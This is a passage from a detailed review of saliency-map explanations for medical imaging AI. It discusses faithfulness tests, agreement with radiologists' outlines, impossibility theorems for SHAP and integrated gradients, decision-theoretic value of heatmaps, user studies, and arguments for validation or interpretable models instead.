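Faithful maps can also score low on repeatability. In the patient with pneumonia in two places, either opacity is enough for a diagnosis. One network may rely mostly on the left opacity and its twin mostly on the right, so faithful maps of the two should differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by the computer program Lean, that no method can be faithful and stable while also ranking every feature when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can rank such features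 in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about one of them. Averaging attributions over many retrained networks restores stability but leaves correlated features tied. The average also describes the group of networks, whereas a doctor receives advice from one.

### Comparing maps with a radiologist's outline

Many evaluations skip these tests and compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease, often with poor results. Arun and colleagues scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the brightest pixels cover the disease and little else. For pneumothorax, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224, against 0.404 for the U-Net. They also averaged all the outlines in the training and validation films into one picture and used it unchanged for every patient. That picture scored 0.142, and only XRAI scored higher.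 For pneumonia, the average picture scored 0.465 and XRAI 0.519.

A team at Stanford University made a similar comparison with seven methods and ten findings on 668 chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to provide a human benchmark. The team measured overlap as the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. It also counted a hit when the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but across the ten findings its overlap was 24% lower than the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% lower.

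These averages hide large differences between findings. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 128% higher. The maps did best on large, compact regions. Overlap rose by about 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the smallest examples of a finding to the largest, and fell by about 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated. It was also lower for ragged shapes. The team suspected the coarse grid behind Grad-CAM, which in its networks had 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. A grid that coarse can't outline a thin or tiny target accurately.

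None of this establishes that the maps misreport the model. For example, the Stanford classifier detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The classifier may have used the device while the map highlighted the wrong place. Or it may have used something that tends to accompany devices, such as signs that the patient was lying in bed, and the map was right. Both explanations could also be wrong. An outline of the device can't distinguish these cases because it shows only where the device is.

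High scores have the same problem, since a map can cover a tumour that the model never used. Agreement with an outline therefore measures localisation, which is closer to plausibility and explanation correctness than to faithfulness. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a chest drain can reveal a pneumothorax while lying mostly outside the outline. They advise using a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to find the disease. This is sensible for a doctor who wants to know where to look, but a separate network's outline doesn't explain the classifier's advice.

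### The clinical guidelines and sixteen methods

Jin and colleagues tried to settle which properties a clinical explanation needs and in what order to test them. They interviewed and surveyed 30 neurosurgeons, who used a prototype that graded brain tumours and showed heatmaps, and drew up five guidelines:

- **Understandability:** clinicians can follow the explanation without technical training.
- **Clinical relevance:** it fits the way they reason about a case.
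- **Truthfulness:** it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is faithfulness under another name.
- **Informative plausibility:** it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.
- **Computational efficiency:** it arrives within a tolerable time.

Truthfulness comes before informative plausibility because a doctor's reaction to a map is only useful if the map describes the model. The guidelines also rule out treating a radiologist's outline as the standard for a correct explanation. A faithful map that differs from the outline may reveal a flaw in the model or a sign of disease that doctors had overlooked.

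The researchers then tested 16 common methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and finding tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. In a deletion test, the best methods beat a random order by about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1 on the brain scans, but no method beat it on the knee scans. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other.

Their most informative test used artificial tumours. Software drew round tumours for one grade and irregular ones for the other, and the researchers placed them in four types of MRI image of the same brain. The shape always matched the label in one type, matched it 70% of the time in another, and carried no information in the other two. The researchers then tested the trained network on images in which only one type was informative, and confirmed that it relied entirely on the type that always matched. Because they knew where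 the evidence was, they could fairly judge a heatmap's faithfulness against the outline of the tumour in that image.

On average, guided backpropagation put 49% of its colouring inside the tumour in the image that mattered, and no method did better. Grad-CAM put 2% there, which is very low even for a method whose coarse grid would spill over the edges of a small tumour. This ranking is close to the reverse of what one would expect from Adebayo and colleagues' tests, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed.

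The results for informative plausibility were little better. For the brain tumours, occlusion maps agreed more with the surgeons' knowledge when the model was right (median score 0.55) than when it was wrong (0.24). But the scores overlapped too much for a doctor to reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one by its map. On the knee scans, no method showed a difference. Speed was a problem for only some methods. Grad-CAM took less than a second per brain scan, while a sampling version of SHAP took about 37 minutes.

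Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods is fit for clinical use. The knee results strongly support this, but the brain results are more mixed. The researchers also admit that nobody has established how faithful a map must be for a given clinical task.

### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

For some methods, better engineering may not be enough to fix the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that meet two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over some reference images. Second, if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature must receive the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

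The proof also assumes a flexible type of model, which ordinary neural networks are, and at least some reference images that lie outside the range of changes under discussion. Now take a question about small changes to a film, such as whether the model is sensitive to a watermark. Someone answers it by applying a fixed rule to the watermark's attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it says yes for a model that is sensitive to the watermark, and its specificity is the chance that it says no for a model that is not. Taking the worst case over all models of each kind, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

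$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently when it changes slightly. Suppose each model scores an image on one feature, the brightness of a marker, which is 0 in the reference image and 0.8 in the patient's film. The marker's attribution must equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. In model A, the score climbs from 0 to 2 as the brightness rises to 0.5, then stays flat. In model B, the score stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.7, then rises steeply, reaching 2 at 0.8 and continuing to climb. The attribution is 2 in both models, but dimming the marker slightly from 0.8 would leave A's score unchanged and cut B's sharply.

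In the example, the attribution is still right about removing the marker completely, which would lower both scores by 2. A doctor may well care more about that than about a slight dimming. When many features interact, attributions no longer match the effect of removal so neatly. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which discards negative totals, so its attributions don't add up as required. It doesn't cover plain gradients either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these give the correct answer when the change is small enough.

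A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also trained real networks. On image data, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. But the features in this experiment were single pixels, and people don't read X-rays one pixel at a time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead.

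Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then testing it directly, by changing the feature and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped the side markers.

### Why a faithful map might still not help

Critics of this approach reply that a method can pass every such test and still not help the people who read its maps. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the scrambling tests of both Adebayo and Arun and was one of the two best methods on breast MRI. Kayser and colleagues also used it to produce the maps in their study. If readers gain nothing from such maps, the method is harder to blame, though Grad-CAM's result on the artificial tumours means it could still be at fault.

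The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study described a problem that more faithful heatmaps would not solve. They understood that the coloured areas were important to the model, but found them puzzling even when they matched their own knowledge. Reading a scan involves finding an abnormality, describing it and working out what it means, and a heatmap helps only with finding it. If the model used the whole image, a heatmap may not help even with that, because a faithful one will colour everything.

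## The case that a faithful map can be useless, as when it marks everything

Orgad and colleagues argue that understandability is separate from faithfulness, because people may be unable to use even an accurate account of a model. If so, making heatmaps more faithful will not by itself make them useful in a clinic. In the extreme case, a heatmap could be faithful but useless because it colours the whole film.

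### Why a map can cover the whole film

Sometimes the model's evidence is spread out. Fluid from a failing heart often seeps through both lungs, and emphysema can damage the lungs from top to bottom. Shortcuts can be widespread too. On some of the films in Zech and colleagues' study, each of the 49 cells was enough by itself to identify the hospital. A map that coloured only one corner of such a film would be wrong.

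The network's design adds to the spread. Each layer of filters combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so every number in the final feature maps depends on a wide area of the film. A small opacity can therefore raise the numbers in cells some distance away.

Enlarging the map spreads the colour further. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a network that reads X-rays 320 pixels wide and ends in a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels across. Their software enlarges the grid by blending each cell's value into its neighbours', so a single high cell tints an area of up to 64 by 64 pixels, with the colour fading towards the edges. That area is about 40 times as large as the 10 by 10 pixel square that would contain a nodule 10 pixels across.

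Plain gradients avoid the coarse grid because they give every pixel its own value, but they have a similar problem. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Faithfulness* that gradients sometimes give almost every pixel some importance. The result looks like speckle across the whole film.

The same attributions can look uniform or sharply patterned depending on how the software scales the colours, a setting the doctor probably knows nothing about. If the software divides every value by the highest one on the film, a map with nearly equal values comes out red all over. If it also sets the lowest value to blue, tiny differences become obvious. Values of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 turn into 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the doctor sees a blue patch, two green ones and a red one.

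### Two exact maps with the same score

For networks like CheXNet, which pass the averages of their final feature maps straight to the output layer, simple algebra shows how little a map has to reveal beyond the model's score. The score *z* is a constant *b*, called the bias, plus the sum of the averages, each multiplied by its weight. An average is a total divided by the number of cells, *N*. Multiplying through by *N* and adding up cell by cell gives

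$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = N\,(z - b)$$

where *M*(*u*,*v*) is the value of the class activation map in row *u* and column *v*. Chapagai and colleagues conclude from this identity that the map is a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. It is not an independent check on the answer.

On a grid of 2 by 2 cells, one film's map could have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another's 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both maps average 1, so with a bias of 0 both films have a score of 1, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.73. Both maps are exact. When the software divides each map by its highest value, the first has one red cell and three blank ones, while the second is red everywhere.

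The doctor already has the probability on her screen, so the map's total adds nothing, and any new information has to come from how the values are arranged. The first map points her to the upper left quarter of the film. The second gives her no reason to start in one place rather than another, and making it more faithful can't fix this because it is already perfectly faithful.

The identity holds only before the software removes negative values. A map of 5, −1, 0 and 0 also adds up to 4, but the doctor sees only the 5. The identity also does not hold for networks with a different final stage, such as the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested alongside their main network.

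### Measuring how concentrated a map is

To compare maps, Chapagai and colleagues use a measure called anatomical enrichment. Software first outlines the chest on each film, including the lungs, the heart and a small margin. Enrichment is then

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution that falls inside the region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of a film, a uniform map puts 60% of its attribution there, and its enrichment is 0.6/0.6, or 1. A map with all its attribution inside the chest reaches 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one with none there scores 0. Hospitals frame the chest differently, so without dividing by the chest's share of the film, a uniform map would seem better focused at a hospital that crops its films tightly.

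A uniform map always scores 1, but other maps can too. On the same film, a map with 60% of its attribution on one opacity and 40% on a marker outside the chest would also score 1. Enrichment measures whether a map favours the chest, not whether it points to the disease. A map that coloured the chest evenly and left the rest blank would get the highest possible score but be little help to a doctor searching the lungs for a nodule.

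Across the study's three sets of test films, which came from four hospitals, the median enrichment of the vision transformer's Grad-CAM maps for flagged findings lay between 0.98 and 1.21, close to the value for a uniformly coloured map. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other about which of the transformer's maps favoured the chest (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). Chapagai and colleagues therefore regard Grad-CAM as a weak method for this network, and its maps do not establish that the transformer's evidence was spread evenly over the films. Readers cannot tell from appearance alone whether a map that covers everything accurately shows diffuse evidence or misrepresents concentrated evidence.

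### What a map is worth to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as a signal and quantifies its usefulness by how much it could improve a decision. The calculation requires the possible states of the world, the available actions, a payoff for each combination of state and action, and the probability of each signal in each state. The value of the signal is the best average payoff someone could achieve with it, minus the best they could achieve without it.

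Suppose a system raises 100 flags, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A doctor gains 1 point for accepting a right flag, loses 1 point for accepting a wrong one, and scores 0 for rejecting a flag. If she knows only these totals, she does best by accepting every flag, which scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, or 0.20 per flag. Now suppose each flag comes with a heatmap that is either concentrated or diffuse, and she knows how often each kind occurs with right and wrong flags. The table shows four possible sets of heatmaps.

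| Maps that are concentrated | Right and wrong flags with a concentrated map | Right and wrong flags with a diffuse map | Best rule | Payoff per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 | Accept all | 0.20 |
| 70% on right flags, 30% on wrong | 42 and 12 | 18 and 28 | Accept only if concentrated | 0.30 |
| 70% on right flags, 70% on wrong | 42 and 28 | 18 and 12 | Accept all | 0.20 |
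| 65% on right flags, 50% on wrong | 39 and 20 | 21 and 20 | Accept all | 0.20 |

Maps that are always diffuse add nothing. The maps in the second row add 0.10 per flag, because most of the diffuse ones accompany wrong flags, which the doctor gains by rejecting. In the third row, most maps are concentrated, and a radiologist might well like using them, but they add nothing because a concentrated map is just as common on a wrong flag as on a right one.

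In the fourth row, a diffuse map carries some information, since it lowers the chance that the flag is right from 60% to about 51%. But accepting the flag still has a slightly higher payoff than rejecting it, so the doctor does the same as before and the map doesn't help her. If the penalty for accepting a wrong flag were 1.2 points instead of 1, the same map would be useful, because rejecting the flags with diffuse maps would raise the payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. The value of a map therefore depends on the penalty for mistakes as well as on the map itself.

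This calculation does not include faithfulness, so every map in the table could be perfectly faithful to the model. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

They also separate what a map contributes by itself from what its user must still find in the image. Let *R*₀ be the best payoff without looking at the film or the map, *R*_map the best payoff with the map alone, and *R*_film the best payoff that anyone could achieve with the film. Then

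$$R_{\text{film}} - R_0 = (R_{\text{map}} - R_0) + (R_{\text{film}} - R_{\text{map}})$$

The first bracket on the right is the explanation's independent value, and the second is its contextual value. Suppose a perfect reader of the films could tell every right flag from every wrong one and would therefore earn 0.60. The maps in the second row then have an independent value of 0.10 and a contextual value of 0.30. Maps that are always diffuse have an independent value of 0 and a contextual value of 0.40.

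Contextual value measures the information that remains in the film for a doctor to extract, so a large value doesn't show that the map is useful. A map can help her extract that information by drawing her attention to an area she had missed, but a map that marks the whole film can't do this.

Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational reader who has the film gains nothing from any heatmap, concentrated or diffuse. The software calculates the map from the film and the model's answer, so the map cannot contain information about the patient that the film lacks. Heatmaps can help only because real doctors miss things, and how much they could help depends on what a doctor already does without them. In the second row, for example, a doctor who had already rejected exactly the 46 flags with diffuse maps from her own reading of the films would gain nothing from the maps.

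Guo and colleagues applied the method to a doctor's decision about whether a patient needs a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none, and 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. Perfect use of the available information would add about 0.12 to the payoff, roughly a quarter of the payoff achievable without any information. By themselves, LIME and SHAP explanations provided only a small part of this gain, less than showing the most similar previous case did. None of the explanations added much to the decisions doctors would have made anyway.

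These figures are rough. The researchers inferred the doctors' decisions by applying rules to written radiology reports. They also had to sort the X-rays and explanations into a limited number of groups, because a calculation on raw images would have found patterns by chance. Sorting heatmaps this way could discard details a radiologist would have used.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, with overlapping margins of error. People can apparently benefit from marks that carry no information, perhaps because the marks make them read more carefully. A diffuse heatmap might likewise make a hurried doctor look more carefully, but so might any other prompt to look again, faithful or not.

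### Where, but not what

Even a sharply concentrated map doesn't show how the model used the area it marks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with two maps of a photograph of a Siberian husky. One shows the evidence that the photograph contains a husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. Somebody who saw only the first might think it explained the correct answer, even though essentially the same map would support the absurd answer that the photograph contains a flute.

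The class activation identity shows how this can happen with exact maps. Suppose the husky map has the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the flute map has 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a bias of 0, the husky scores 2 and the flute only 0.25. But after the software divides each map by its highest value, the two pictures are identical. Both correctly show that all the evidence came from the upper left cell, but neither shows what in that cell suggested a dog.

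Rudin objects to showing only the map for the correct label because this hides such cases. A single photograph shows that the problem exists, but not that it is common. Rudin expects it to be common because many saliency maps mainly trace edges, which are the same whatever the label. Grad-CAM calculates new weights for every class, so its maps for two diagnoses can differ, but they don't have to. Pneumonia and a partly collapsed lung can both appear as a white area at the base of the lung, and a map highlighting that area would fit either diagnosis. Rudin proposes replacing black-box models with ones that people can interpret directly.

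*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of the same point. The researchers trained a vision transformer to distinguish benign from malignant tumours on lung CT scans, with 86% accuracy. Its attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each patch of the scan, highlighted the nodules. Radiologists judge a nodule partly by its edge, since a spiky outline suggests cancer and a smooth one a harmless growth. A bright patch over the whole nodule might reassure a clinician, but it doesn't show whether the network used the edge, the size or something else.

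Orgad and colleagues see this as a reason why so much work on explaining AI fails to change what people do. They write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate". They want researchers to name the people who will use an explanation, specify the decision it should support, and test whether that decision improves. A developer can use a detailed analysis of the network to repair it, while a clinician needs an explanation in terms of the features that doctors reason with. Orgad and colleagues are arguing about how researchers should judge their work, and they do not measure how often heatmaps fail.

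Some tasks may require only a location. Wang and colleagues distinguish where a model's evidence lies from what visual features it consists of, and they say saliency maps show the first. They consider this enough for initial screening for eye damage caused by diabetes, where doctors already understand the damage well and the system refers suspicious cases to a specialist. For breast cancer diagnosis, they also ask for features that radiologists recognise and have standard terms for, such as masses and calcifications. The objection that saliency maps show only location is therefore stronger for diagnosis than for screening.

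### What radiologists see in a highlighted area

In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested whether highlighting an area on a lung cancer screening scan is enough for radiologists to agree on what it contains. They made occlusion maps for 20 CT scans, 10 from patients with cancer and 10 from patients without. The AI had misclassified two of the scans with cancer and three of those without. At a radiology conference, 36 radiologists described the highlighted areas in the terms they would use in a report, producing 1,009 annotations of 41 areas.

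The radiologists agreed unanimously on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 areas, or 12%. Unanimity is hard to reach with about 25 annotations per area. If each had an independent 95% chance of carrying the most common label, all 25 would match only 28% of the time. Average agreement was much higher, ranging from 50% on the cancers the AI had missed to 72% on the benign scans it had classified correctly. Still, if one doctor takes the marked spot for a nodule and another takes it for a blood vessel, the map can hardly give them the same reason to trust the AI.

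On the three benign scans that the AI had classified as malignant, most radiologists labelled the highlighted area a nodule. They also used some of the words associated with cancer, such as "indeterminate" and "lobulated", more often than on the benign scans that the AI had classified correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists could not rule out some of these false alarms from the highlighted areas alone. The areas looked suspicious to radiologists too, so seeing them gave little reason to reject the AI's advice.

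The design limits what the experiment can prove. Radiologists saw a single slice of each scan, although they normally scroll through many slices to tell a round nodule from a blood vessel seen end-on. They also knew the AI's answer, which may have influenced their descriptions. Nobody described the scans without maps, so some of the disagreement may reflect how hard the images were to interpret.

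### "Very broad and generic"

Complaints about maps that mark too much come from a study of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for MRI scans that combined two networks, one taking in the wider context of the image and the other responding only to small patches. The researchers hoped the combination would produce more precise heatmaps as well as better diagnoses. The classifier was right on about 95% of scans.

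Seven radiologists then assessed the heatmaps for five scans. They described some as "too generic" or "very broad and generic" and complained of colour outside the relevant muscles, in one case beyond the body part of interest. In a questionnaire, none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on the same five scans. On average, 30% of the maps' attribution fell inside the outline, but the share ranged from 6% to 80% across the scans.

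Diffuse disease does not explain these results well, because distal myopathy usually affects only one or two muscle groups in a given slice. Not all the complaints were about excess colour, as some radiologists called the maps incomplete. A few found individual maps "fairly useful", and one map was praised for separating healthy from diseased muscle.

The study is weaker evidence that faithful maps can be useless, because its maps may not have been faithful. In a deletion test, the researchers blurred the highest-ranked parts of each scan first, then started again and blurred the lowest-ranked parts first. If a map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall much faster in the first case. The difference averaged 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is practically nothing. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues attribute this to the diffuse, edge-based patterns that the classifier relies on. They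 may be right, but maps that marked the wrong places could give the same result. The radiologists' answers do establish that they wanted maps to be specific. If the classifier does rely on diffuse patterns, a more faithful map would not satisfy them either.

### Faithfulness scores and users' predictions

A more direct test is to score several kinds of map for faithfulness and see whether the best-scoring kind also helps people most. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) did this with photographs of everyday objects and animals instead of medical images. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation.

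In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Accurate predictions would suggest that participants had learned something about the model from the maps. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical measures, three of them meant to measure faithfulness.

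| Method | Measures on which it scored best, out of 7 | Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 18.1 | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 20.3 | 39% |
| LIME | 1 | 21.3 | 40% |

Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores overall, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lead over both other methods was statistically significant when people estimated accuracy, but only its lead over LIME was significant when they predicted single photographs. Participants trusted the three kinds of map about equally and were about equally satisfied with them, so asking which they liked would not have revealed the difference in performance.

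These results are a reason not to choose a heatmap method by its scores alone, but they do not show that faithfulness is irrelevant. In two of the three groups, participants made better estimates for the classes on which the maps did better in a deletion test. On the other two measures of faithfulness, better scores either had no clear relationship with participants' estimates or were associated with worse ones. The methods also differed by only two or three percentage points. Every participant saw maps, so the experiment cannot show whether any method was better than no map.

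The ranking may not apply to a hospital's own software, because predicting how a classifier will do on photographs of dogs is a different task from deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. Kares and colleagues chose participants who might one day assess AI models, which makes their results more relevant to people who buy or monitor imaging software than to doctors reading a scan.

### When a diffuse map can help

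Defenders of heatmaps can reply that some diseases are diffuse. If fluid has spread through both lungs, the map should colour both lungs, and a small red patch would be suspicious. The payoff calculation supports this reply. Suppose that the 100 flags are all for fluid in the lungs, and that maps are diffuse on 70% of the right flags and 30% of the wrong ones. The doctor should accept the flags with diffuse maps and reject the rest, which gives the same payoff as before, 0.30. Diffuse maps are therefore useful whenever their frequency differs enough between right and wrong flags to change the doctor's decision.

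To benefit from the maps, the doctor has to know what the map for each finding should look like. Suppose the system also raises 100 flags for lung nodules, where the pattern is reversed and diffuse maps accompany 30% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones. Across all 200 flags, 60 of the 100 diffuse maps accompany right flags, and so do 60 of the 100 concentrated ones. A rule that treats every diffuse map alike therefore can't help the doctor tell right flags from wrong ones, even though the maps are informative about each finding separately. Radiologists know which diseases are widespread and could apply different rules fairly easily. Less specialised doctors, who have more to gain from the AI advice, may find this harder.

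The other reply is that a map that marks everything may be a warning. A model should be able to flag a single small nodule without using the whole film, so a map that is red all over suggests that it used something else, perhaps a difference in brightness or sharpness between hospitals. The film-wide maps in Zech and colleagues' study came from a network that was recognising hospitals. But a coarse grid, noisy gradients or a method that suits the network poorly could produce the same picture, so the doctor would know that something might be wrong but not what.

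She would also have to decide what to do about the patient in front of her. If the model relies on a shortcut that covers the whole film, its maps may be diffuse on right and wrong flags alike, as in the first row of the table. Rejecting every flag would then reduce her payoff from 0.20 to 0. But if the system had moved to a new hospital where only 40 of its 100 flags were right, rejecting them all would raise her payoff from −0.20 to 0. The map doesn't show which situation she is in, but a count of right and wrong flags at her own hospital could, so the warning is more useful to the people who monitor the system than to her.

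### What sparser maps leave out

Developers could also avoid the problem by showing less. Boggust and colleagues argue that every saliency method already leaves out some information. They compare a heatmap to a model's accuracy figure, which is useful because it reduces a complicated record to something people can grasp. They think complete faithfulness is not a sensible goal for a heatmap, since only something like a printout of all the network's weights would achieve it. It is more useful to ask which information a method should leave out, and for which user.

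Several methods give up detail to produce cleaner maps. LIME favours explanations with few regions. SmoothGrad averages away much of the speckle in plain gradient maps. Sufficient input subsets, another method, looks for a minimal set of pixels that alone keeps the model's confidence above a chosen level. These maps are easier to read at a glance than one that colours the whole film.

Showing only the strongest part of a map is most clearly a problem when the evidence is diffuse. Suppose the four cells of a map hold 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and the software shows only the highest. The doctor sees one red quarter, which accounts for 27.5% of the total. If she finds healthy lung there, she may reject advice that rested mainly on the other three quarters. Something similar can happen when a patient has pneumonia in two places and either opacity is enough for the diagnosis. A minimal set of pixels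 needs to include only one of them, so a doctor might conclude that the model had missed the other.

Sparser methods also tend to depend on more settings, as Boggust and colleagues found when they compared 12 of them. Someone has to decide how many regions to show or how strongly to smooth the map, and a different choice can produce a different picture of the same model. In a hospital, the software vendor would often make that choice.

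Boggust and colleagues learned from discussing these trade-offs with three radiologists that radiologists are used to background noise in medical images and use it to judge how uncertain a measurement is. A very clean heatmap could therefore convey more certainty than is warranted. The researchers suggest that plain gradients may suit chest X-rays better than LIME, partly for this reason and partly because LIME can produce a different map each time it runs. Radiologists in the myopathy study wanted more specific maps, but the two findings may be compatible, since a radiologist could reasonably accept faint speckle around a clear signal and still object to strong colour over irrelevant muscle. With three interviews in one study and seven participants in the other, both samples are too small to represent radiologists in general.

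The experiment with photographs offers little support for making maps as sparse as possible. Kares and colleagues measured conciseness in two ways, and the two measures ranked the three methods in opposite orders, so at least one is a poor measure of what people would call conciseness. One measure was entropy, which is higher when attribution is spread more evenly. Higher entropy was associated with worse estimates of the classifier's accuracy among participants who saw guided backpropagation, as expected if sparser maps are more useful, but with better estimates among those who saw Grad-CAM. One possible reason for the Grad-CAM result is that some objects fill most of a photograph, so a broad map is right for them.

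## The case for replacing explanations with testing or with simpler models

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that hospitals should rely on thorough testing, as they do with drugs, instead of explanations of individual diagnoses. In their view, a doctor can do without reasons if the test results are good enough. Rudin, who published the husky and flute maps, also rejects heatmaps, but she thinks doctors need reasons, and that these must be the ones the model actually used. She wants developers to build models whose reasoning people can read directly.

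### Testing instead of explaining

Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) sets out Ghassemi and colleagues' argument before disputing it. A heatmap shows only where the model's evidence lay, so the doctor has to guess what it was, and people tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. If a red patch covers a faint opacity, for example, the doctor will probably conclude that the model detected the opacity, although it may have responded to a wire in the same patch. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

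The argument is about explanations of single cases. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps this way on their COVID-19 classifier.

Ghassemi and colleagues ask for "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible to justify using a system on patients. They want evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that the system does not disproportionately affect marginalised groups. A high AUC on films from one hospital would not meet this standard.

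People who favour testing over explanations argue that if a trial is enough to justify a drug, a comparable trial should be enough to justify a classifier. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because randomised trials have shown that they work. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism scientists still don't completely understand.

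Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. Unlike a tablet, which is the same in every hospital, an AI system can become less reliable when its input changes, as can happen when a new scanner alters every film a classifier receives. Trials are also slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date.

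These are good reasons to keep monitoring a system after its trial. They are also reasons for developers to use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before spending money on a trial. But they don't show that a doctor needs a heatmap for each patient.

### When to override a well-tested system

A trial measures how often a model is right across a group of patients, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time. If a trial finds that 90 of every 100 flags are right, a doctor who accepts them all makes ten mistakes. To do better, she has to recognize some of the ten wrong flags, and the 90% figure doesn't help her do that because it is the same for every flag.

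More detailed test results help a little. Suppose 80 of the flags are on films taken in the X-ray department, and 76 of those are right. Another 20 are on films from a portable bedside machine, and 14 of those are right. She now knows to be more careful with the bedside films. But a flag on one of these still has a 70% chance of being right, and she can't tell from the trial which six are wrong.

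Cinà and colleagues think that explanations can help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI on a particular patient, but their best example uses health records rather than images. An explanation might show that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, which gives her a specific reason to doubt the prediction. A single pixel, unlike an entry in a record, has no meaning of its own. They concede that when a map highlights an area where the doctor recognises a kidney, she can't know whether the model recognised a kidney too. For images, they largely accept Ghassemi and colleagues' point. A doctor can't tell from average performance when to override the system, but that doesn't mean she can tell from a heatmap.

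Holm's own objection to relying on testing alone concerns shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He borrows a case in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than a less drastic treatment. The objection is persuasive for treatment recommendations but weaker for a pneumonia flag, which rarely leaves the patient with a comparable choice. Holm also accepts that proven accuracy is sometimes enough.

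### How a prototype model reads a mammogram

Rudin argues that an explanation can't match a black box completely, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin would therefore constrain the model from the start, so that people can follow its actual calculation.

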